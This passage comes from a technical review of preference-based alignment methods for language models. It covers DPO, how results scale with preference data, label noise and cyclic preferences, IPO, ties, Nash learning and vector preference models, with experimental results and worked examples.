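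One response is to optimise win rate directly. Two-stage RLHF does this, apart from its KL penalty, when a Bradley-Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath tested direct optimisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, two public datasets and an AI judge that supplied all the labels. They varied the win-rate objective, the strength of the penalty and the source of the preference rates. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some versions made the model much worse. Using the judge's exact preference rates instead of a learned reward model's estimates did not reliably improve the results.

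The best predictor of a good result was how far each run had reduced its own training loss. The choice of objective had no clear effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that methods which optimise win rate have a more suitable objective than DPO but are harder to optimise. The experiments used one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so optimisation may be less difficult with other algorithms or larger models.

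Adding more offline pairs to the training set does not resolve the mismatch, because the loss still measures how well the model predicts preferences rather than how often its responses win. A developer would gain more from collecting new comparisons between the current model's responses and a fixed opponent's. These measure win rate directly, so the developer can use them to choose which saved version of the model to keep, even without training on them.

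## What happens when real preference datasets grow

Developers usually judge extra preference data by benchmark scores rather than by excess loss. In published experiments, scores tend to rise, then level off or fall. But the datasets grow in different ways across experiments, and what is added often matters more than the number of pairs.

### New prompts and repeated prompts

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) developed a family of open models based on Llama 3.1, using a DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. When every preference pair had its own prompt, scores on several benchmarks rose noticeably as the dataset grew. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

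They also enlarged UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, by pairing the same responses in more ways. The three versions had 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, and the largest used nearly all six possible pairs for each prompt. The average score was about the same with 383,000 pairs as with 64,000, though scores fell slightly on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and open-ended requests.

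New prompts did not always help either. Adding one more set of real users' requests to the smaller model's best mixture lowered the model's average score from 62.3 to 61.6, although Lambert and colleagues kept those requests in the larger model's mixture. Preference pairs about mathematics and code did not improve mathematics or code scores. *Olmo 3* also reports that a larger share of code prompts unexpectedly lowered code scores.

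Sampling more responses to the same prompts made no difference in an experiment on instruction following. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations with several constraints, such as a word limit. For ordinary DPO, they chose the response that satisfied more constraints. That response could still break a constraint that the rejected one obeyed, which would teach the model to ignore that constraint. Their alternative reverses each constraint that the chosen response broke, so that the response satisfies everything in the revised prompt. For example, a limit of under 200 words becomes a minimum of 200.

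The table gives the percentage of constraints that the trained models satisfied on SysBench, a test of 500 five-turn conversations. Before training, the model satisfied 71.9%.

| Pairs | Ordinary DPO | Reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80.6 | 83.5 |
| 15,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| 20,000 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that 5,000 pairs were enough for DPO. At the three dataset sizes, ordinary DPO satisfied every constraint on 66.7%, 67.6% and 66.8% of the 2,500 turns. Each figure has a standard error of at least 0.9 points, so the test could miss a small improvement. Training on the reversed pairs did better at every size, but its loss also includes an extra margin term, so the data may not account for the whole advantage.

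Scores on programming problems rose more clearly as the data grew. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write 15 solutions and a set of tests for each problem. They ranked the solutions by which tests they passed, giving more weight to tests that good solutions passed. They then trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on different shares of about 114,000 pairs, using the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the chosen solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

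| Share of the pairs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 57.4 |
| 25% | 32.9 | 55.1 |
| 50% | 36.6 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 41.5 | 60.7 |
| 100% | 42.1 | 61.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as gradually levelling off. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved eight more problems after the third quarter of the data was added and one more after the last quarter. Gains also shrank on MBPP, but with only one score at each dataset size, a second run could easily change the shape of the curve.

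*Olmo 3* reports that DPO performance did not rise steadily with more data, so the team tuned dataset size in the same way as the learning rate. The paper also stresses stopping early. The team trained for a single pass, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps, and some of the decline may come from training for too long rather than from the extra pairs. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in the run described earlier, where win rate fell while test loss was still improving.

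### Choosing pairs from a larger pool

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept one pair per prompt but selected it from a growing pool of responses. They sampled between 5 and 400 responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and scored them with a reward model. When they paired the best response with the worst, as is usual, larger pools brought no lasting improvement in win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered them for some models.

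The choice of rejected response caused the problem. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five responses lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 400 about 3 below. A response that bad may be a kind of failure that the model almost never produces, so learning to avoid it may help little. When Xiao and colleagues instead used the worst of only five responses as the rejected one, with the best of the whole pool still as the chosen one, win rates generally rose as the pool grew to 200.

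With 400 responses per prompt, this rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best response with the worst. Yet pairing best with worst had the lowest training loss of the six ways tested for choosing the rejected response, so a developer who used that loss to choose a dataset would have picked the wrong one.

Selection can also make a dataset smaller. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. An AI judge rated every solution on five qualities, such as whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in any one quality brought accuracy on hard problems within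 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full dataset. Even 1,000 selected pairs raised accuracy on these problems by up to 2.3 points over the original model. Because size and selection changed together, these results do not show how well 5,000 random pairs would have worked.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets using the same training settings. TuluDPO, the dataset of about 271,000 pairs from Tülu 3, performed best. They then built a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from all five. For the first version, they kept pairs if the prompt was clear and a separate reward model also preferred the chosen response. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

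| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference data | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information-seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. UltraMix improved as it grew, and the last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the total, raised the two averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Djuhera and colleagues had chosen those pairs because the earlier versions had too few like them. The experiment therefore supports adding data that fills a gap, as well as removing data that does harm.

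### Pairs written by weak models

DPO can improve a model even when both responses in each pair come from models no better than it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with the supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and built new pairs from the Tülu 3 preference prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every chosen response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

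A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response, using pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Supervised training on the chosen responses reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1. The model learned to prefer more headings, and nothing in the comparisons indicated when to stop. Adding more pairs of three headings against two would not have fixed this.

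They also built 21 datasets from the same prompts, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Average scores after training ranged from below the starting model's 57.2 to about 63, even though the number of prompts stayed fixed. Scores rose with the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. In the two datasets that made the model worse, the largest model wrote the chosen responses and another strong model wrote the rejected ones, so DPO may have made good responses less likely.

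Improving the chosen responses added little once they were as good as the trained model's own. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses consistently help, but it agrees with the experience of Olmo 3's developers. *Olmo 3* reports that modernising the UltraFeedback method with a better judge and stronger models brought no gain and sometimes lowered scores. The developers fixed this by including responses from weak models and using the worst response in each set as the rejected one.

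*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the biases that can arise when a single pair of models writes the whole dataset. Such data underperformed on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model even with prompts designed for that model, so this way of generating data may not work equally well for every model.

### Why scores level off

A curve can flatten without a structural floor. If excess loss comes only from estimation error, an excess loss of 0.020 with 5,000 pairs falls to 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.005 with 20,000, so each doubling gains half as much as the one before. On a benchmark with a standard error of about a point, such a curve soon looks flat. Shi and colleagues' runs, described earlier, used only 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, so a floor would be even harder to detect in them.

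The most likely explanation for two of the plateaus is redundant prompts. The extra pairs in the enlarged UltraFeedback and in the SysBench experiment covered the same prompts or conversations as the original pairs, so they added little information about new situations. Gains also shrank in the code experiment, where each pair had its own problem, but many of those problems may have been similar.

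Label noise could also limit the gains. Djuhera and colleagues found that a separate reward model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of their five datasets. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors. Removing the mismatched pairs also makes the remaining pairs easier to fit with a single score, so UltraMix's success does not prove that the discarded labels were wrong.

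Other experiments suggest that a fair amount of disagreement about labels has little effect on model performance. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, about a fifth of the labels changed, but the average score moved only from 63.4 to 62.9. Lambert and colleagues compared five AI judges on the same 10,000 prompts and got average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. However, labels without useful information can hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues formed pairs at random instead of by rank, their model's HumanEval score fell from 31.5% to 21.3%.

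Labelling noise can also look like a structural problem. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences perfectly, with A beating B 90% of the time, B beating C 90% and A beating C 98.8%. If careless labelling reverses a quarter of the answers at random, the recorded rates become 70%, 70% and 74%. The log-odds of these rates miss the Bradley-Terry condition by 0.63, even though the underlying preferences satisfy it. More labels of the same quality would estimate the distorted rates more precisely but would not correct them.

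Benchmarks can also fail to show improvement. When Lee and colleagues used increasingly strong models to write the chosen solutions, scores on science and code kept rising, but mathematics scores hardly changed. They suggest that Nemotron-8B was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve. In another experiment, its mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% whether the chosen solutions were right or wrong, even when wrong solutions were chosen over right ones. A benchmark score may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model has learned the preferences in its labels.

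Saturation does not explain every plateau, however. In *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 79.6% on the MATH benchmark after DPO and 87.3% after later reinforcement learning, so DPO had not reached the benchmark's ceiling. The reinforcement learning used new feedback, including automatic checks of answers, so the improvement does not show that DPO's objective was the obstacle.

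Training settings are another possible cause, because the best learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps can all depend on dataset size. Huang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which could have limited what the model learned from 20,000 pairs. Poor coverage might have contributed too. Lambert and colleagues got better average scores when the pairs included responses from the model they were training than when every response came from other models.

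The structural limits described earlier could produce a plateau, but these experiments are poorly suited to detecting one of those limits, the inability of a Bradley-Terry model to fit cyclic preferences. Most of the labels come from scores given to each response separately, such as a judge's rating, a reward model's output or a count of satisfied constraints. Such labels cannot form a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model can fit them as closely as desired by widening its score gaps. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in the experiments by Geng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, Pukdee and colleagues' theorem guarantees a good fit as long as the two models answer independently.

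For most of these datasets, using scores therefore adds little or no excess loss, so their plateaus must have other causes. The same conclusion does not follow for datasets in which people compare responses directly and disagree. A restricted policy remains a possible cause in all the experiments. Djuhera and colleagues varied model size, from about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the number of pairs in UltraMix. But the mix of tasks changed along with the number of pairs, so we cannot tell from their results whether a restricted policy limits the gains from more data.

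### A test for a structural floor

A decisive experiment would first measure the floor without training a language model, and then check whether DPO stops there. To measure the floor, researchers could take 500 prompts with three responses each and have 40 people each compare all three pairs for every prompt, which requires 60,000 labels.

To avoid the upward bias in estimates of triangle-curl, they could split the 40 people into two groups and calculate each group's triangle sum separately. Multiplying the two sums gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the squared sum, because the groups' sampling errors are independent. If preference rates are near 70%, votes on different pairs are independent, and the true curl is zero, the average over 500 triples has a standard error of about 0.03. A curl of 0.22, the earlier rough estimate for data in which one triple in 20 is a strong cycle, would be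 easy to detect. Unanimous pairs would need a small correction to keep their log-odds finite.

The researchers would also record who gave each label and repeat some questions after a delay. Inconsistent answers to a repeated question would reveal carelessness. If each person's answers fit a single ranking but the pooled rates do not fit a Bradley-Terry model, the misfit comes from disagreement between people. The researchers could then use the pooled rates to calculate the lowest excess loss that any set of scores could reach.

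The training runs would vary one thing at a time. One design uses 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 other prompts, each with three responses, and collects 1, 4 or 16 labels for every pair. Using 1,000 prompts with 16 labels per pair takes 48,000 labels, as does using 16,000 prompts with one label per pair, so comparing the two would show whether repeated labels or more varied prompts help more. The researchers would repeat the runs with models of several sizes and with different shares of the weights trainable. They would also retune the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps for each combination, and use several random seeds.

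They would judge every run by its excess loss on the 500 measured prompts, which the repeated labels make it possible to estimate. A benchmark score could not replace this, because a floor of 0.01 in the loss might not change any benchmark noticeably. The possible causes of a plateau would then have different effects:

| Cause of the plateau | Change that would lower the excess loss |
|---|---|
| Too few labels per pair | More labels on the same pairs |
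| Redundant prompts | New prompts, with the same total number of labels |
| Poor training settings | Retuning |
| Restricted policy | A larger model or more trainable weights |
| Single scores | None of the above, but a predictor that does not use scores would do better |

For the last row, the researchers could train a model that reads both responses together and predicts the preference directly. This model can represent cycles, but it might also do better just because mistakes are easier to spot when two answers are side by side. To separate these effects, the researchers would fit scores to the measured rates for every triple, including those in the training set. They would then draw artificial labels from the resulting Bradley-Terry model and repeat the training with the same prompts and responses. If DPO's excess loss levels off at the calculated floor with the real labels but continues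 towards zero with the artificial ones, single scores are the cause.

To check coverage separately, people would compare fresh responses from each trained model with those of a fixed opponent and record the model's win rate. If excess loss keeps falling but the win rate does not improve, the problem lies either in responses the preference data does not cover or in the mismatch between loss and win rate.

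The largest combination needs 768,000 labels, which would be expensive to collect from people. An AI judge could supply them at lower cost if it compared the two responses directly instead of rating each one, and if the researchers sampled its answer several times. The experiment would then measure the floor for that judge's preferences, which may differ from the floor for people's preferences.

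## Which limits other alignment methods share

If such a test showed that DPO had reached a structural limit, the developer could try another method. Many alternatives change only the loss and still give each response a single score. Others train the policy differently once they have the scores, and still others compare two responses directly without scoring either.

### Other losses on the same pairs

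Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. As in the DPO loss, let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the log of a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Write

$$h=\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)$$

for the gap between the two log-ratios. The IPO loss for a pair is then

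$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, each label pulls the implicit reward gap, $\beta h$, towards 1/2 in favour of the chosen response. When people disagree, their labels pull in opposite directions. If a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, the best gap for that pair alone is $p-\tfrac12$. The gap stays finite even when everyone agrees, which prevents the overfitting described earlier. With $\beta=0.1$ and a unanimous preference between two responses, IPO multiplies the odds of the preferred one by $e^5$, or about 148, whereas under DPO the odds grow without limit.

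IPO also has a sum-to-zero condition, but it applies to the amounts by which preference rates exceed 50%. Score differences can match $p-\tfrac12$ on every pair only if these amounts sum to zero around every three responses. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. IPO fits exactly if A beats C 90% of the time, because the two 20-point margins add up to 40. DPO fits exactly if A beats C 84% of the time. Neither method fits the two-thirds cycle, and with equal numbers of each comparison both give its three responses equal scores. Wills and colleagues note that the same test works for any method based on score differences. It finds the predictor that would minimise the loss if each pair could be treated separately, then checks whether that predictor's outputs sum to zero. How much a failure matters depends on the loss.

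IPO is less affected when the condition fails, because its objective does not require an underlying reward. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution and the policy class is unrestricted, IPO converges to the policy that maximises the average win rate against the dataset's responses minus the KL penalty. That policy exists even when preferences are cyclic, but it depends on which responses the dataset contains, as any ranking by Borda count does.

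Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses in which, at $\beta=0.1$, IPO favours the fourth and DPO favours the first. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time and loses to the other two. If all pairs are equally common, DPO should also rank the fourth response first with unlimited data, because that response has the highest Borda count, about 69% against 50% for the first. Uneven sampling, too few labels or incomplete training are therefore more likely explanations for the disagreement.

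IPO does not solve the problem of a restricted policy either. In the earlier example with three responses and one weight, the 50:5:5 mixture of comparisons moved DPO in the wrong direction, to $\theta=0.40$. IPO's squared loss on the same mixture is lowest at about $\theta=0.10$. The error is smaller, but the policy still makes the best response less likely, and its mean reward falls from 1.00 to 0.97.

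Other popular losses also keep the single score. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups SimPO with DPO and RLHF as methods that assume a Bradley-Terry model. ORPO also drops the reference policy, and combines supervised training with a comparison of the two responses' odds. KTO learns from responses individually marked as good or bad, which makes data easier to collect, but these marks cannot record a cycle of preferences.

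### Labels that allow ties

Standard DPO needs a winner in each pair, so developers often discard pairs that labellers cannot rank. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that also allow ties. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and otherwise ties, where $d$ is the implicit reward gap and $\alpha$ is a threshold. With $\alpha=\log 3$, equally good responses tie half the time. At the same threshold, a gap of 0.85 gives the first response a 44% chance of winning, a 44% chance of tying and a 12% chance of losing.

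The gap $d$ is still a difference between two scores. In the second model, Davidson's, the ratio of wins to losses is exactly $e^d$, so the non-tied votes must satisfy the same sum-to-zero condition as before. Neither model separates indifference from disagreement. If wins and losses are equally common, the best-fitting gap is zero whether most people called a tie or half strongly preferred one response and half the other.

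Ties carry useful information. For one translation test, Chen, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as chosen, lowered translation quality. The versions of DPO that modelled ties avoided this loss, and training on ties kept the policy closer to the reference policy.

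*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rao-Kupper formula with a smaller threshold. Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B were trained on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, up to 30% of them ties. The method predicted preferences better than DPO, even when the training data contained no ties. The gain without ties must come from the threshold, which requires a larger gap before a pair counts as settled, rather than from including ties as an outcome.

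### Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward

Training a separate reward model does not remove the score limit, because the reward is also a single score. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy even when no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. Their proof assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. On the two-thirds cycle, for example, both methods leave the reference policy unchanged when all comparisons are equally common.

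Two-stage RLHF can do better than DPO when the policy is restricted, because it searches for the highest reward rather than the closest fit to the preference comparisons. It also draws fresh samples during training, which help with coverage.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that maximising even a correct reward may not produce the policy that people prefer most often. Suppose a developer can choose between two policies. One writes a response with reward 10 in 30% of cases and reward 0 in the rest, while the other always writes a response with reward 2. The first has the higher mean reward, 3 against 2, but under a Bradley-Terry model people prefer the second policy's response 62% of the time.

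### Nash learning as a two-player game

Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Its prediction for one pair doesn't constrain its prediction for another, so it can represent a cycle. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair approaches the true preference rate, however common that pair is in the dataset. A developer who collects data in rounds can therefore keep training one preference model on the new data, whereas the best Bradley-Terry reward may change as the mix of responses changes.

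This flexibility costs data, since the model has more to estimate, as the earlier comparison of methods on Chatbot Arena votes showed.

Pairwise preferences do not directly say which response is best, so Nash learning turns the choice into a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

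where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ averages the preference rate over responses from the two policies. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other.

Take the two-thirds cycle again, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a policy produces the three responses with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against opponents that always give the same response are

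$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}&\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac16(c-b),\\
\text{against B:}&\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac16(a-c),\\
\text{against C:}&\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac16(b-a).
\end{aligned}$$

The three differences in brackets sum to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, so some opponent wins more than half the time. The only safe policy therefore has $a=b=c=\tfrac13$. If the cycle comes from three equal groups with different favourites, each group gets its favourite a third of the time.

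In practice, each player also pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference policy already produces the three responses equally often, the equilibrium is still an equal mixture. If it produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium is about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. The policy moves towards C because C beats A, the most common response. DPO trained on equal numbers of each comparison would stay at 80%, 10% and 10%.

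Offline IPO multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the response's win rate against the dataset. Online sampling draws the pairs from the current policy instead, so the win rate is against that policy, which gives the equilibrium formula above. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe online IPO as finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. A policy with one probability per response can therefore handle cyclic preferences, as long as the method doesn't require score gaps to predict every individual preference.

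Nash learning does not always preserve variety. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. They also show that if a fixed number of labellers rank the responses at random, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ responses. The assumption of random rankings suits matters of taste better than questions with a correct answer.

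Pooled disagreement also remains a problem for Nash learning, despite its better worst-case guarantee. In the earlier example of a bland response and an offensive one, Nash learning without a KL penalty would always produce the offensive one, because a majority prefers it.

### Computation and stability

Finding the equilibrium is harder than minimising a loss on fixed data. If each update moved fully to the best reply to the current policy, training on the two-thirds cycle would go from A to C to B and back to A. Averaging over past policies stops the circling but requires storing and sampling from several language models.

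Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. With $\beta=0.1$, that bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that updates use exact win rates, so it gives little indication of how many updates a real language model needs.

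Munos and colleagues also tested a practical version of Nash learning on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. Policies did best when trained against a blend of the current policy and a small share of the reference policy, and one of these beat a two-stage RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The win rate was 48.9% when training used only the current policy as the opponent, and 14.8% when it used only the reference policy. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two used different learned models and they did not tune the settings closely.

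Every update requires fresh responses from the policy and its opponent, and a judgement between them. Research on such methods has continued. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) empirically studies a variant called direct Nash optimisation, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images.

### Responses as vectors

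A preference model that reads two responses together needs a separate evaluation for every pair. Comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, and the answer can depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $(a_i,b_i)$, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

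$$a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every $b$ equals 1, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The two-thirds cycle can be represented by placing A, B and C at equal angles around a circle of radius 0.895. Each response then beats the next with log-odds of $0.895^2\times\sin 120°$, or 0.69, as required. With long enough vectors, the method can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. It needs only 100 evaluations to compare 100 responses.

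In the version presented at a 2025 conference, the vector model predicted preferences on four artificially cyclic datasets with 100% accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. On RewardBench, a test of ordinary preferences, the best vector model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains may come from the vectors being easier to learn. Cycles probably do not explain them, because each RewardBench comparison is between two responses, and a single score can order any one pair correctly.

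The benefit for the final language model is less clear. The same work used both kinds of preference model to train Llama 3 8B in 12 matched runs. In all 12, the vector model gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, but made the answers longer. In one of the final rounds, the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens. After an adjustment for length, the vector model's win rate was lower in 10 of the 12 runs. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

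### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect model of pairwise preferences contains only what the comparisons record. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this limit can prevent a language model from learning the best strategy, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons of its own latest responses. Their argument does not depend on people disagreeing.

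They treat a language model as a set of strategies acquired in pretraining, and later training determines which strategy the model uses on which prompt. Problems arise when the model cannot identify in advance which strategy a prompt needs. The following table adds numbers to one of their examples. The model has to use the same strategy on all three problems, and each entry is the value of the resulting answer.

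| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The careful strategy is the best choice overall, but it does not give the best answer to any problem. The direct strategy beats it on two problems out of three and has the highest Borda count. If the careful strategy's answers were worth only 0.1 each, every comparison would come out the same way, but the direct strategy would be the best choice. No algorithm that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

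Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable value by a factor of at least order $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. The bound holds only when there are far more possible prompts than the model can distinguish. A model that could recognise each problem would choose the best strategy for it, and comparisons would be enough to train it.

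Inconsistent labels provide some of the missing information under the logistic rule that DPO assumes, but only if we know how consistency relates to value. If the probability of preferring one answer is instead its share of the two answers' combined value, then values of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same preference rate as 0.2 and 0.1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the possible shortfall under this second rule is at least of order $m$. When an automated judge always gives the same label for a given pair, as in some recent datasets, we can't infer the strength of a preference from its consistency.

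One experiment used 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which went back to check or revise its steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, usually preferred the answer without backtracking. This supports the claim that comparisons can discourage careful reasoning. But it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and the experiment did not include training a model on these labels to see whether its accuracy fell. A real dataset would also include pairs in which only the careful answer was right.

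A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking different questions. If labellers call a tie unless one answer is much better, the careful strategy ties with the direct one on the first two problems and wins on the third. This works when a coarse standard of success is enough. Numerical ratings are more general. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which a number of ratings proportional to $\log^2 m$ keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. But the ratings must measure the value that matters, and a rating of 7 must mean about the same across people and prompts.

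The table shows how the limits discussed so far affect these methods, as well as AuxDPO and online DPO. "Reduced" means that a method lessens a limit under the conditions given earlier but does not remove it.

| Method | Preferences that no single score fits | Restricted policy | Strength of preference hidden by the labels | Responses missing from the data | Main cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
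| DPO | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Fixed pairs and a reference policy |
| IPO | Remains, though its goal needs no Bradley-Terry reward | Remains | Remains | Remains | Similar to DPO |
| SimPO and ORPO | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | No reference policy to limit movement |
| KTO | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Labels on individual responses |
| DPO with ties | Remains | Remains | Reduced if labellers reserve wins for large differences | Remains | Tie labels and a threshold |
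| AuxDPO | Remains | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Two extra variables per training pair |
| Online DPO | Remains | Reduced in some cases | Remains | Reduced | Fresh responses and labels |
| Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward | Remains | Reduced | Remains | Reduced | A reward model and fresh responses |
| Nash learning with a pairwise model | Removed if the pairwise model is accurate | Reduced | Remains | Reduced | Fresh responses from two policies, and less stable training |
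| Policy training with a vector preference model | Removed if the vectors are accurate | Reduced | Remains | Reduced | A vector model and fresh responses |
| Numerical ratings added to comparisons | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Reduced | Remains unless the ratings cover new responses | Ratings that are comparable across people and prompts |
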